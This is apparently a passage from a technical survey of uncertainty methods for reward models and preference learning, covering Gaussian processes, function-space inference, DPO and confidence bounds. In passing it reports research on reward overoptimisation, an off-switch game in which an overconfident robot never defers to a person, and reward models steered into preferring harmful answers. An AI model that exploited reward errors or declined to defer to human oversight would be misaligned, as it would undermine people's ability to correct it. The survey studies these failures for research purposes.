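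Real embeddings are much richer than this, and the Breakout result shows that frozen features can register unfamiliar behaviour. The quality of the features still matters. Brown and colleagues warn that features learned only from a few ranked play-throughs may fit those rankings and miss what the true reward depends on. They therefore also trained the features to predict the player's actions, the next screen and the time between two screens, and to reconstruct the screen. Combining the two kinds of training worked better than using either alone. For language models, *RewardUQ* found that methods with frozen embeddings need to start from a model already tuned on preferences.

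Tuning the embeddings on preferences and then fitting the head to the same comparisons can understate the uncertainty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a Laplace approximation to a head of about 512 weights after ordinary training, which leaves the training procedure unchanged, and uses the result to choose which pairs people should compare. But H treats the embeddings as known. If the same comparisons shaped them, other embeddings might have fitted those comparisons equally well and scored new answers differently, and H leaves out that uncertainty. Using separate data for the embeddings and the head would avoid counting the comparisons twice, though the head would still inherit any mistakes in the embeddings.

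## Can the uncertainty be placed on rewards or predictions instead of weights?

Anyone choosing between two answers needs to know how uncertain the difference between their scores is. The weights matter only through that difference, and many weight settings give the same scores. For example, the units in a 64-unit layer can be reordered in 64! ways without changing any score. A posterior over weights therefore contains much detail that affects no prediction. Some methods avoid this by putting the probability distribution on the reward function itself, and others train a network to output a distribution over people's choices.

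### Gaussian processes over reward functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. To specify one, a modeller chooses a mean for each input, usually zero, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs.

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a Gaussian process as the prior over a reward function f, with no network and no weights. Their simplest kernel is

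k(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²),

where xⱼ is feature j of item x, and κ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Two nearly identical items have a covariance close to 1, so their scores are almost the same. For the choices, they assume that a person's liking for each item is its score plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. This gives the probit likelihood

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 s)),

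where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The Bradley–Terry model uses Gumbel noise and gets the logistic curve instead. After rescaling, the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, so the choice between them matters little.

Suppose every answer's score has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the noise s is 1, and one person picks A over B. Answer C is very similar to A, so their scores have a correlation of 0.8, and all other pairs are uncorrelated.

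| Answer | Average score after the vote | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| B | −0.40 | 0.92 |
| C, similar to A | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| D, unlike the others | 0 | 1 |

Nobody has compared C with anything, but the model now gives it a 65% chance of being preferred to B, against 67% for A. The model's uncertainty about D is unchanged, which mean-field inference often fails to achieve.

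The posterior still has no simple form, because a Gaussian multiplied by a probit curve is lopsided. Chu and Ghahramani prove that finding its peak is a convex problem, so it has only one peak, and they use a Laplace approximation there. This approximation also gives an estimate of the evidence, which they use to choose κ and s. Expectation propagation is the main alternative. It replaces each comparison's likelihood with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors one at a time until the means and variances match. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) describes it as more accurate than Laplace but slower.

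The computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, while extra comparisons of the same items add little. For 100,000 distinct texts, the covariance matrix takes 40 gigabytes at 4 bytes per entry, and factorising it takes about 3 × 10^14 operations, or half a minute on a chip that does 10^13 per second. Ten times as many texts need 100 times the memory and 1,000 times the computation. The search for the peak repeats the factorisation at every step, and the whole search must be rerun for each setting of κ and s.

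A linear head with a Gaussian prior on its weights is a Gaussian process whose kernel is the prior variance times z·z′, the dot product of the two embeddings. Using a Gaussian process therefore adds something only if its kernel is nonlinear. Very wide networks are one principled source of such kernels. A wide network's output is a sum of small random contributions from many hidden units, so under an independent Gaussian prior on the weights it tends to a Gaussian as the width grows. The kernel is then the average product of a hidden unit's outputs at x and x′. Foong and colleagues' infinitely wide reference, which chose informative measurements well on the naval dataset, was a Gaussian process of this kind.

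That kernel depends only on the network's design and the prior, so the comparisons cannot change which texts the model treats as similar. Real reward models seem to gain a lot from learning these similarities, judging by how much *RewardUQ*'s frozen-embedding methods benefited from a language model already tuned on preferences.

Distance-based kernels also work poorly when there are many features. If two items typically differ by 0.5 on each feature and κ is 1, their covariance is 0.78 with two features and about 10^−222 with 4,096. The model would treat every text as unrelated to every other, so no comparison would help it predict the reward of a new answer. With a much smaller κ, nearly all pairs would seem about equally similar. Embeddings have fewer effective dimensions than this example assumes, but a developer would still need to find a kernel that suits them.

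### Teaching a robot to play mini-golf

Bıyık and colleagues used only two features, the speed and angle of a robot arm's shots with a golf ball. Each of ten people privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations. It showed people pairs of shots and learned from their choices, using a Gaussian process with a Laplace approximation.

They removed the arbitrary constant from the scores through their choice of prior. Their kernel subtracts a term from the usual kernel so that a chosen reference behaviour has a score of exactly zero, with no variance. For a language model, where people compare only answers to the same prompt, this method would need a reference answer for every prompt.

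Ten people each answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus 5 random test questions. The Gaussian process with questions chosen by information gain correctly predicted 74% of the test answers. The same model with random questions and a linear reward with chosen questions each predicted 62%. The difference is only 6 answers out of 50, so the evidence is thin. Ratings of the robot's final shot differed more, at 6.9 out of 9 for the Gaussian process with chosen questions, 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions and 3.4 for the linear reward. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme of speed or angle, so it cannot direct the robot to a target in the middle.

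In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually matched it. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows down with many features and still requires someone to design them.

### Four approximations in an assistance game

Small problems like these make it possible to test whether a better approximation to the posterior leads to better decisions, which is hard to do with large networks. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran this test on a version of the off-switch game in which the person sometimes chooses wrongly.

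Suppose the robot estimates that its proposed act is worth m more than doing nothing, with variance v, and the person's noise has a standard deviation of 1 for each option. Acting is worth m and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to the person, in a simplified form of their formula, is worth

m Φ(m/√(v + 2)) + (v/√(v + 2)) φ(m/√(v + 2)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. If v is zero, only the first part remains. It is smaller than m when m is positive and below zero when m is negative, because the person sometimes chooses wrongly and the robot believes it already knows the answer. A robot with a point estimate therefore never defers to a person who makes mistakes. With v = 1 and m = 0.2, deferring is worth 0.34 and acting only 0.2. The robot defers whenever m is between −0.59 and 0.59.

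Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and let the robot decide using one of four versions of the posterior:

- the single most probable utility function, which they treat as equivalent to a regularised neural network;
- a Laplace approximation;
- expectation propagation;
- the exact posterior, a skewed Gaussian process, from which predictions need sampling.

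The robot with the point estimate never deferred. The other three made similar decisions, and the skewed process came closest to the optimum. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty.

The formula helps explain why the approximations differed so little. If an approximation gives a variance of 0.8 instead of the true value of 1, the threshold for deferring falls from 0.59 to 0.47, which changes the decision only for estimates between those two numbers. But all three approximate posteriors keep the correlations between scores, and mean-field inference drops correlations. In the earlier example with weights for detail and politeness, the mean-field fit put the variance of an unfamiliar gap at 0.38 instead of 3.8. This lowers the threshold from 2.4 to 0.22, so a robot using mean-field inference would act alone in many cases where it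 should ask. The experiment supports using approximations that take little compute and keep correlations, but gives little evidence about those that drop them. It was also a favourable test, because the utility functions came from the kind of process that the robot assumed.

### Variational inference over functions

Neural networks scale better than Gaussian processes, so researchers have tried keeping the network but doing inference over functions instead of weights. This removes the extra KL penalty that arises when an approximation over weights covers only one of many equivalent weight settings. For the reordered copies of a 64-unit layer, that penalty was about 205.

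Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) state in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that if the prior and the approximation use the same network, the KL divergence between their distributions over functions is never larger than the KL divergence between their distributions over weights. The function-space ELBO is therefore at least as close to the log evidence as the weight-space ELBO.

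Function-space inference also offers a better way to choose a prior, because people have beliefs about functions, such as that similar answers should get similar scores. A Gaussian process can express this belief, so a natural approach is to use one as the prior and a neural network to approximate the posterior.

Burt and colleagues prove that this plan fails, because the KL divergence from any ordinary network to such a prior is infinite. For example, suppose a linear model has one weight for detail and one for politeness. Answer A has zero politeness, answer B has zero detail, and answer C is as detailed as A and as polite as B. The model's score for C is then always the sum of its scores for A and B. A typical Gaussian process allows any three scores, so it gives this exact relation probability zero. The KL divergence is infinite whenever the approximation gives positive probability to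 something that has probability zero under the prior. A larger network can produce more kinds of function, but it has finitely many weights, so the same problem arises with a large enough set of answers.

Burt and colleagues stress that a network can still approximate a Gaussian process very well, so the problem is the measure of distance. Early methods avoided the infinite distance by comparing the two distributions only at a few random inputs. Burt and colleagues tested this approach on linear regression, where the exact posterior is available, and found that every version overfitted to some extent. The version that drew new inputs at each training step worked best.

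Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, keep the divergence finite by using the same network for the prior and the approximation. The exact divergence is the largest over all finite sets of inputs. They linearise the network so that its outputs are Gaussian, then take the largest divergence over a few randomly drawn sets of context points, an estimate they call crude. The method's main attraction is that the developer chooses where the context points come from and can specify high uncertainty there. For a reward model, these points could be the strange texts that optimisation produces, if the developer knew in advance what they would look like. However, the prior still comes from a distribution over weights, which removes much of the reason for placing the uncertainty on functions.

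*Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) keeps the Gaussian process prior and changes the divergence. It adds a small amount of variance to both distributions, so that nothing has a probability of exactly zero. For example, the prior might treat two answers' scores as independent while the approximation treats them as always equal, with each score having variance 1. Without the added variance, the divergence is infinite. Adding 0.01 to each variance makes it 2.0, and adding 10^−10 makes it 11.2. The penalty therefore depends on how much variance the developer adds, though Cinquin and Bamler report that their results were stable over a wide range.

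They had the best average rank on 11 regression datasets, ahead of mean-field inference and linearised Laplace. For modelling ocean currents from 20 measurements, a prior based on fluid physics helped, but an exact Gaussian process with the same prior did better than any of the networks.

In their image experiments, the quality of the model's uncertainty depended heavily on the context points. They trained on pictures of clothes and tested whether the model's uncertainty could identify images from another dataset. The model classified 85.3% correctly with random noise as context points, and 99.7% with images of handwritten Japanese characters. The log-likelihood on clothes was slightly worse with the characters than with noise. A developer who can guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like can thus get very good uncertainty estimates for them.

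Two papers avoid the infinity in other ways. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) keeps the ordinary inference over weights and adds a penalty on functions that fit the desired prior badly, which amounts to changing the prior on the weights. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) builds on a method that draws a limited number of functions from the prior and approximates the posterior with weighted sums of them. This method works without a formula for the probability of a function under the prior, and such a formula is rarely available.

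### Training a network to output the posterior

All the methods so far repeat the inference for each new dataset. Amortised inference instead trains a network once, on many small datasets, to produce an approximate posterior for a new dataset in one forward pass.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) places the uncertainty on predicted preferences. Its reward model reads a few example comparisons along with a prompt and two answers, and outputs a Beta distribution over z, the probability that someone judging by the same standard as the examples would prefer answer A. A Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, which act like vote counts. Starting from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), seven votes for A and one for B give Beta(8, 2), while seventy-nine for A and nineteen for B give Beta(80, 20).

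Both distributions have a mean of 0.8, so they make the same prediction about the next vote. Their standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.04. If the next person picks B, the mean falls to 0.73 in the first case and to 0.79 in the second. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model outputs only the probability, 0.8.

The vote-counting rule is exact, since the Beta distribution is conjugate to a yes/no outcome, but it applies only to repeated votes on the same pair. The example comparisons come from other prompts, and no formula says how many votes each one is worth. The network has to learn that. For each answer it outputs a utility u and a confidence c, and combines them as

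μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = softplus(c_A) + softplus(c_B) + 1.

Here softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. The result is Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ), where μ is the mean and τ the total vote count. If A is the answer the person picked, the training loss is

−E[log z] + λ_N KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)).

This is a negative ELBO with its penalty weighted by λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so the penalty weakens as N grows. Both terms have exact formulas, so training needs no sampling.

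Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single recorded choice, this loss has a unique minimum at τ = 2 + N/λ. The same calculation works when votes on a pair are split, and the table gives results for λ = 0.1.

| Examples | Votes on the pair | Best Beta distribution | Mean | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All for A | Beta(11, 1) | 0.92 | 12 |
| 1 | 60% for A | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 12 |
| 16 | All for A | Beta(161, 1) | 0.99 | 162 |
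| 16 | 60% for A | Beta(97, 65) | 0.60 | 162 |

The mean depends on the votes, but the confidence depends only on N and the developer's choice of λ. Sixteen examples about news summaries would give the same optimal τ for a legal contract as sixteen examples about contracts. A trained network may deviate from the optimum on unfamiliar inputs, but the loss does not encourage lower confidence there. This makes τ hard to interpret as a measure of missing data.

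The examples change the model's predictions. On RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that had seen no examples got 70.2%, so the method needs dozens of examples to match it on a conventional test. Its advantage is that the examples can change the standard it uses to judge answers. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, the model followed the reversed preferences up to 89% of the time, even when that meant preferring harmful or dishonest answers. Whoever picks the examples therefore has a lot of control over the reward.

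They also reversed only some of the examples and checked whether the model's choices shifted in the same proportion. On a safety dataset with 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained with examples, 0.25 for the Beta model without the KL penalty, and 0.10 for the full method. Almost all of the improvement came from the KL penalty rather than the Beta distribution.

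They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on 500 others. It reached 53.8% with their reward, 51.4% with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with a program that checked the final answers. The 12-problem lead over the ordinary reward model could easily be chance. With λ = 0.5 instead of 0.1, accuracy with their reward was 50.2%.

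The reward in that test was softplus(c) × u, the utility multiplied by a confidence factor, which brings back the problem of the arbitrary constant. Suppose one answer has a utility of 2 and a confidence factor of 3, and another has a utility of 3 and a confidence factor of 1. Their rewards are 6 and 3. Subtracting 10 from both utilities leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but the rewards become −24 and −7, so their order reverses.

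Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, amortise a smaller part of the inference. At each step of a solution, their reward model estimates the probability that the language model will reach the right answer. The model has several reward heads, and a small additional network sets the weight of each head for each solution. The training data include up to 16 completions of each partial solution. If 12 of 16 succeed, a head that predicted 0.8 has a likelihood about seven times that of a head that predicted 0.5, so with equal priors it should get 88% of their combined weight. The network learns to predict such weights for new problems, where no completions are available. A final step shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores, using the same kind of exponential tilt as the cautious rewards that Hahami and colleagues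 analysed.

On four sets of problems with images, the average calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for a standard model. A competing method that outputs a Beta distribution had an error of 0.29, so outputting a distribution does not guarantee well-calibrated probabilities. Picking the best of 16 solutions gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the standard model and 54.3% for taking the most common answer.

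### Scores that vary between people

A simpler change is to have the reward model output two numbers for each answer, a mean and a variance. This is a mean-and-variance reward model. If A has mean μ_A and standard deviation s_A, and likewise for B, then

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

The variance describes how much people disagree about the answer. Suppose a bland answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a divisive answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and a poor answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The bland answer beats the poor one 99% of the time and the divisive answer beats it 63% of the time, but people split evenly between the bland and divisive answers. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first two win rates would predict that the bland answer beats the divisive one 98% of the time.

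Distributional preference learning extends this idea. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced it in 2023 to deal with hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is judging and by which standard. Their models output a distribution over scores for each answer, either a Gaussian or a set of probabilities for different score levels.

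They also showed that ordinary preference learning combines hidden standards much as a Borda count does, ranking answers by how often they beat the others. Suppose 60% of judges value helpfulness and rank the answers to a risky request as full answer, partial answer, refusal. The other 40% value safety and rank them in the opposite order. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1, the full answer wins with an average of 1.2, against 1 for the partial answer and 0.8 for the refusal. The score distributions also show that 40% of judges give the full answer 0, while every judge gives the partial answer 1. A cautious developer could therefore rank the answers by their 20th-percentile scores and choose the partial one. The researchers reported that their approach found hidden context in chatbot data and made a language model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed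 to get harmful answers from it.

A similar conflict can arise within one person. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose between options they cannot rank makes their answers look like random errors. They let people keep both options, then fit a Gaussian process with two utility functions, where a person rejects an option only if another beats it on both. In a simulated example, 100 such choices were enough to recover the shape of both functions.

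None of these variances measures a lack of data. If 6 out of 10 people prefer an answer, a uniform prior gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.14 for the true share of people who prefer it. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the standard deviation is 0.015. People disagree just as much in both cases, so a mean-and-variance model that fits well should output the same variance for both. For a legal contract unlike anything in the training data, it outputs whatever variance its network extrapolates, which may be small. Subtracting that variance from the reward would penalise the gold and silver necklaces, where the data already show that tastes differ, and could leave the contract's reward almost unchanged.

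Training several such models separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two networks predict mean rewards of 1 and 3 for an answer, each with a variance of 0.25. The average variance, 0.25, estimates the disagreement between people, and the variance of the two means, 1, estimates the uncertainty about the mean reward. The second estimate has all the weaknesses of an ensemble, including that it misses mistakes every network shares.

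## Can preference learning do without a posterior?

A developer can avoid the posterior by training the language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model, or by keeping a single estimate of the reward and proving a bound on its error without assuming a prior. Both methods avoid the integral over weights, but most versions give a system little warning when its learned reward is unreliable.

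### The reward inside a language model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that RLHF already uses. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a language model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref for the model before preference training, called the reference model. RLHF looks for the π that maximises the average reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. If π can be any distribution at all, the best one is

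π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer. Nobody can compute it for a language model, but taking logarithms and rearranging isolates it:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Any trained language model therefore has an implicit reward, a scaled log ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in r(A) − r(B). Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO). If a person picks A over B, it is

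−log σ(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B))).

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.25 each and all other answers 0.5 in total, β is 1, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for everything else. Then Z is 1.43, and the best model gives A a probability of 0.48 and B 0.17. The log ratios of the best model's probabilities to the reference model's are 0.64 for A and −0.36 for B. They differ by exactly 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A over B is 0.73. Z cancels when the log ratios are subtracted, so this prediction doesn't require computing it.

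DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Training doesn't require generating answers, because each step uses only the probabilities of two recorded answers under two models. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On news articles, which the models had not trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. The largest model tested had 6 billion weights.

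### Still a single weight setting

The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with a different formula for the score, and minimising it produces one network. However many votes there are, the output is a log ratio with no measure of how many other networks would have fitted the votes equally well.

Overconfidence also has a more direct effect than in a separate reward model, because the scores come from the language model's own probabilities. When votes are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. With β = 0.1, predicting a choice with 98% confidence means a gap of 4, so the odds of A against B must rise by a factor of e^40, or about 2 × 10^17, relative to the reference model. Azar and others responded with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which penalises the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target. This keeps the gap from growing without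 limit and lets developers train to convergence. But the target is the same after one vote as after a hundred unanimous ones, so IPO limits confidence without measuring how much the data justify.

DPO can also move probability to answers that nobody has judged. Suppose training lowers the probability of A from 0.25 to 0.10 and that of B from 0.25 to 0.01. With β = 1, the gap in implied reward is 2.3 in favour of A, so the loss is low, but 0.39 of the probability has moved to other answers.

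Rafailov and colleagues saw performance fall slightly late in training in one dialogue experiment and asked whether reward overoptimisation was the cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* has since found overoptimisation in direct alignment methods, even though they have no explicit reward model.

### An error that a posterior would share

The exact solution for π* assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over answers, which a real network can't do. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the network can express. Which reward is closest depends on which pairs of answers people compared.

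Their example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where the average reward is 2. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People's choices imply a reward gap of 1 between these two, and with β = 1, DPO fits that gap by raising θ to about 1. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the best answer is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 1.85. Reinforcement learning on an accurate reward model would have lowered θ and raised the average.

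This mistake occurs even with unlimited comparisons from people who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With that much data, a posterior over θ would concentrate near 1. Putting a distribution over the weights of a DPO model would therefore not reveal the mistake, whereas a reward model that can score each answer independently would learn the right order.

A language model is far more flexible than a model with one parameter, so the example shows what can happen but not how often. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss so that the implicit reward can move outside the range the network can express. In their tests on real language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

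### Dropout near the output

Applying Monte Carlo dropout near the end of the network gives DPO an uncertainty estimate with the least extra computation. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria et al., 2023) measures how much an answer's probability varies between random masks, each of which switches off a different set of units. *RewardUQ* tested a version that applies dropout right before the output layer, so the rest of the network needs to process each answer only once.

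DPO partly solves the problem of the arbitrary constant by requiring the probabilities of all answers to sum to one. But suppose one mask gives A and B probabilities of 0.48 and 0.17, and another gives them half as much and puts the rest on other answers. The preference for A over B is the same under both masks, but each answer's implicit reward differs by 0.69 between them, a standard deviation of 0.49. As with other reward models, it is better to use the uncertainty of the gap between the two rewards.

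Mehta and colleagues use the estimate to choose which comparisons to request. For each prompt, they draw several answers and compute an upper and a lower bound on each answer's chance of beating a typical answer from the reference model. They then pick the prompts with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound, and request a comparison between the answer with the highest upper bound and one chosen at random.

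They tested this on language models with up to 8 billion weights and four datasets, using GPT-4o mini in place of human labellers. With a limited number of labels, the method improved performance by over 13% relative to baselines. The results were noisy, and they could not do many repeated runs. They also compared the method with choosing prompts and answers at random, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the dropout estimate and how much from asking about promising answers. Dwaracherla and colleagues separated the two effects, using small networks instead of dropout to estimate uncertainty, and found that the uncertainty estimates helped.

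One of the datasets roughly tests whether a model declines to answer when it would be wrong. It contains quiz questions from the television show *Jeopardy!*, with preferences that rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. On questions it would have got wrong, the actively trained model declined to answer more often than the randomly trained one, and it almost never declined when it would have been right. But both models still answered most of the questions they should have declined.

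Dropout of this kind covers only the last part of the network, which is a serious weakness if it is meant to warn of unfamiliar inputs. If the earlier layers represent an unfamiliar legal contract much like a familiar news summary, the contract's predicted reward will vary little across dropout masks. As with any dropout at a fixed rate, the uncertainty estimate also does not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

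### Penalising uncertain pairs

Uncertainty can also enter DPO through its loss. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) addresses bad labels. Let ρ be the implicit reward gap in favour of the answer the person picked. As in any Bradley–Terry training, each comparison's gradient is scaled by σ(−ρ), so comparisons that contradict the model have the most influence, whether the model or the label is wrong.

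They take the RLHF objective, replace each reward r with r − u, where u is its uncertainty, and repeat the derivation of DPO. The loss becomes

−log σ(ρ + u(A) − u(B)).

When ρ is 0, the picked answer has an uncertainty of 1 and the rejected answer has none, the comparison's influence falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the uncertainties are swapped, the influence rises to 0.73 and training pushes the rejected answer down harder. If both answers are equally uncertain, the uncertainty terms cancel and the influence does not change, even though caution seems most sensible for such a pair.

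Houliston and colleagues prefer a version that avoids the cancellation by multiplying each reward by exp(−u/τ), where u measures uncertainty and τ is a constant. Like the confidence-weighted reward of Hong and colleagues, the result depends on where the scores' arbitrary zero is set, and uncertainty raises any negative reward. The prompt-only term β log Z(x) no longer cancels, because the two answers have different factors. They drop it, arguing that Z is probably close to 1.

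The uncertainties came from an ensemble of five small reward models, each trained on 90% of a dialogue dataset. The same ensemble scored the answers that a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, with 355 million weights, gave to 500 prompts.

| Answers | Average score, all prompts | Average score, 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| DPO | 0.00 | −0.27 |
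| DPO with subtracted uncertainty | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| DPO with multiplied uncertainty | 0.10 | −0.08 |

The penalised rows use the middle of three penalty strengths. The gain from multiplication is several times the standard error of about 0.01, but the same ensemble supplied the penalties and did the scoring, and it predicted only 67% of people's choices correctly. Any mistake its members share would make the method look better than it is. The plain DPO model had also barely improved on its starting point.

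The method also gives up much of what made DPO attractive, because the developer still has to train reward models. It applies the penalty only to pairs that people have already compared, but overoptimisation comes mainly from answers outside that set. After training, the language model provides no uncertainty estimate for new answers.

### Confidence bounds

Confidence bounds do give a warning for each answer, and they need no posterior. For a linear head with weights θ on an embedding z, the interval is

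θ̂·z ± c √(zᵀV⁻¹z),

where θ̂ is the fitted head and V is the simplified curvature matrix of a linear head, which counts every comparison equally. A Bayesian head uses nearly the same square root. The difference lies in c, which comes from a proof that the intervals contain the true rewards for, say, 95% of the datasets one could have collected, whatever the true weights are. The proof does need a limit on the size of the true weights, which does some of the work of a prior.

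The guarantee makes the intervals wide. In the bound that Mehta and colleagues use for their theory, c is 2B + √(2Φ + 1 + log(2/δ)), where B limits the size of the reward function, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and Φ measures how much the comparisons could reveal. For d linear features and T comparisons, Φ is roughly d log T. With B = 1, 64 features, 1,000 comparisons and a 5% chance of failure, c is about 32, whereas a Bayesian would normally use 2.

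Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that subtracting the width can be necessary. They assume the reward is linear in d known features. For problems with suitable data, a cautious system that ranks answers by their lower bounds falls short of the best possible reward by about √(d/n) after n comparisons. For any n, a system that trusts the best-fitting reward falls short by at least 0.1 on average on some of these problems.

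More data can fail to help. Suppose people compare answers A and B thousands of times, but compare C with A only once. C is one point worse than A, so the single vote has a 27% chance of going to C. When it does, C's fitted score rises as high as the limit on the weights allows, and the system picks C. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27 points, no matter how often people compare A with B. A wide enough interval on C's score prevents this.

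If C is in fact the best answer, caution makes the opposite mistake and rejects it. The guarantee therefore assumes that the data cover the best answer reasonably well. Without that coverage, a cautious method can reject a good option, as Brown and colleagues' cautious ranking did with the Breakout agent.

When the system can ask more questions, it can use the upper bound to explore and the lower bound to make its final choice. Mehta and colleagues do this with a kernel. For linear features, they prove that the shortfall on even the worst prompt shrinks at a rate of d log T/√T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of comparisons. With a 4,096-feature embedding, that expression stays above 1 until T reaches about 9 billion, ignoring constants. In simulations where the prompt and the answer were each a single number, the method did better than random questions within 500 comparisons.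 For language models, they had to replace the proven intervals with the dropout estimate, so the guarantee does not carry over.

Among the methods without a posterior, confidence bounds come closest to showing which reward estimates are unreliable. But as with a Bayesian head, if the embedding leaves out a difference between two answers, the bounds cannot reflect it.

### Regret bounds for deep reward networks

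For a reward model that learns its own features, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the regret, which is the average reward lost by picking the answer with the highest learned score instead of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, after N comparisons the regret is at most

N^(−k / ((d + 2k)(3 − 2α))).

Here d is the number of inputs, k is the smoothness of the true reward function (roughly, how many times one can differentiate it), and α describes how clear people's preferences are. The result rests on four assumptions:

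- A true reward function exists and is bounded.
- It has smoothness k.
- There is a fixed set of possible answers, and people have compared all of them often enough to connect them.
- On most prompts, people clearly prefer the best answer to each alternative. The share of prompts on which its chance of winning is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)).

The last of these, the margin condition, helps because small errors in the scores can't change the choice when the best answer scores far above the others. At α = 0 the condition imposes no restriction, and as α approaches 1 near-ties vanish. The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the bound.

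| Inputs and smoothness | No margin (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | Clear preferences (α near 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10, k = 10 | 512 | 64 | 8 |
| d = 10, k = 1 | 7 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^7 | 4,096 |
| d = 4,096, k = 1 | over 10^3,000 | over 10^2,000 | over 10^1,000 |

The guarantee is informative only for very smooth rewards with few inputs. A language model's reward probably depends on far fewer dimensions than its embedding has, but the theorem doesn't use that. The theorem also prescribes the network's depth and width. For 50,000 comparisons, 4,096 inputs and a smoothness between 1 and 2, it requires about 200,000 layers, each billions of units wide.

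Luo and colleagues' experiments used 10 inputs, two possible answers and 16,384 training comparisons. As networks grew, regret fell and then rose, and a broad range of sizes came close to the lowest regret. Replacing some comparisons with near coin tosses raised regret and made it vary more between runs. Luo and colleagues take this to support filtering out ambiguous pairs. That would make sense for labelling mistakes, but for chatbot answers it would also delete the evidence that people want different things.

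A regret bound is one number for the whole system, averaged over prompts, so even a tight bound couldn't show which answers the system should doubt. The bound also assumes that people have compared every answer often enough, and it grows without limit as comparisons involving some answer become rare. That assumption excludes the cases that matter most, because optimisation finds answers that nobody has compared.

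### When no score fits

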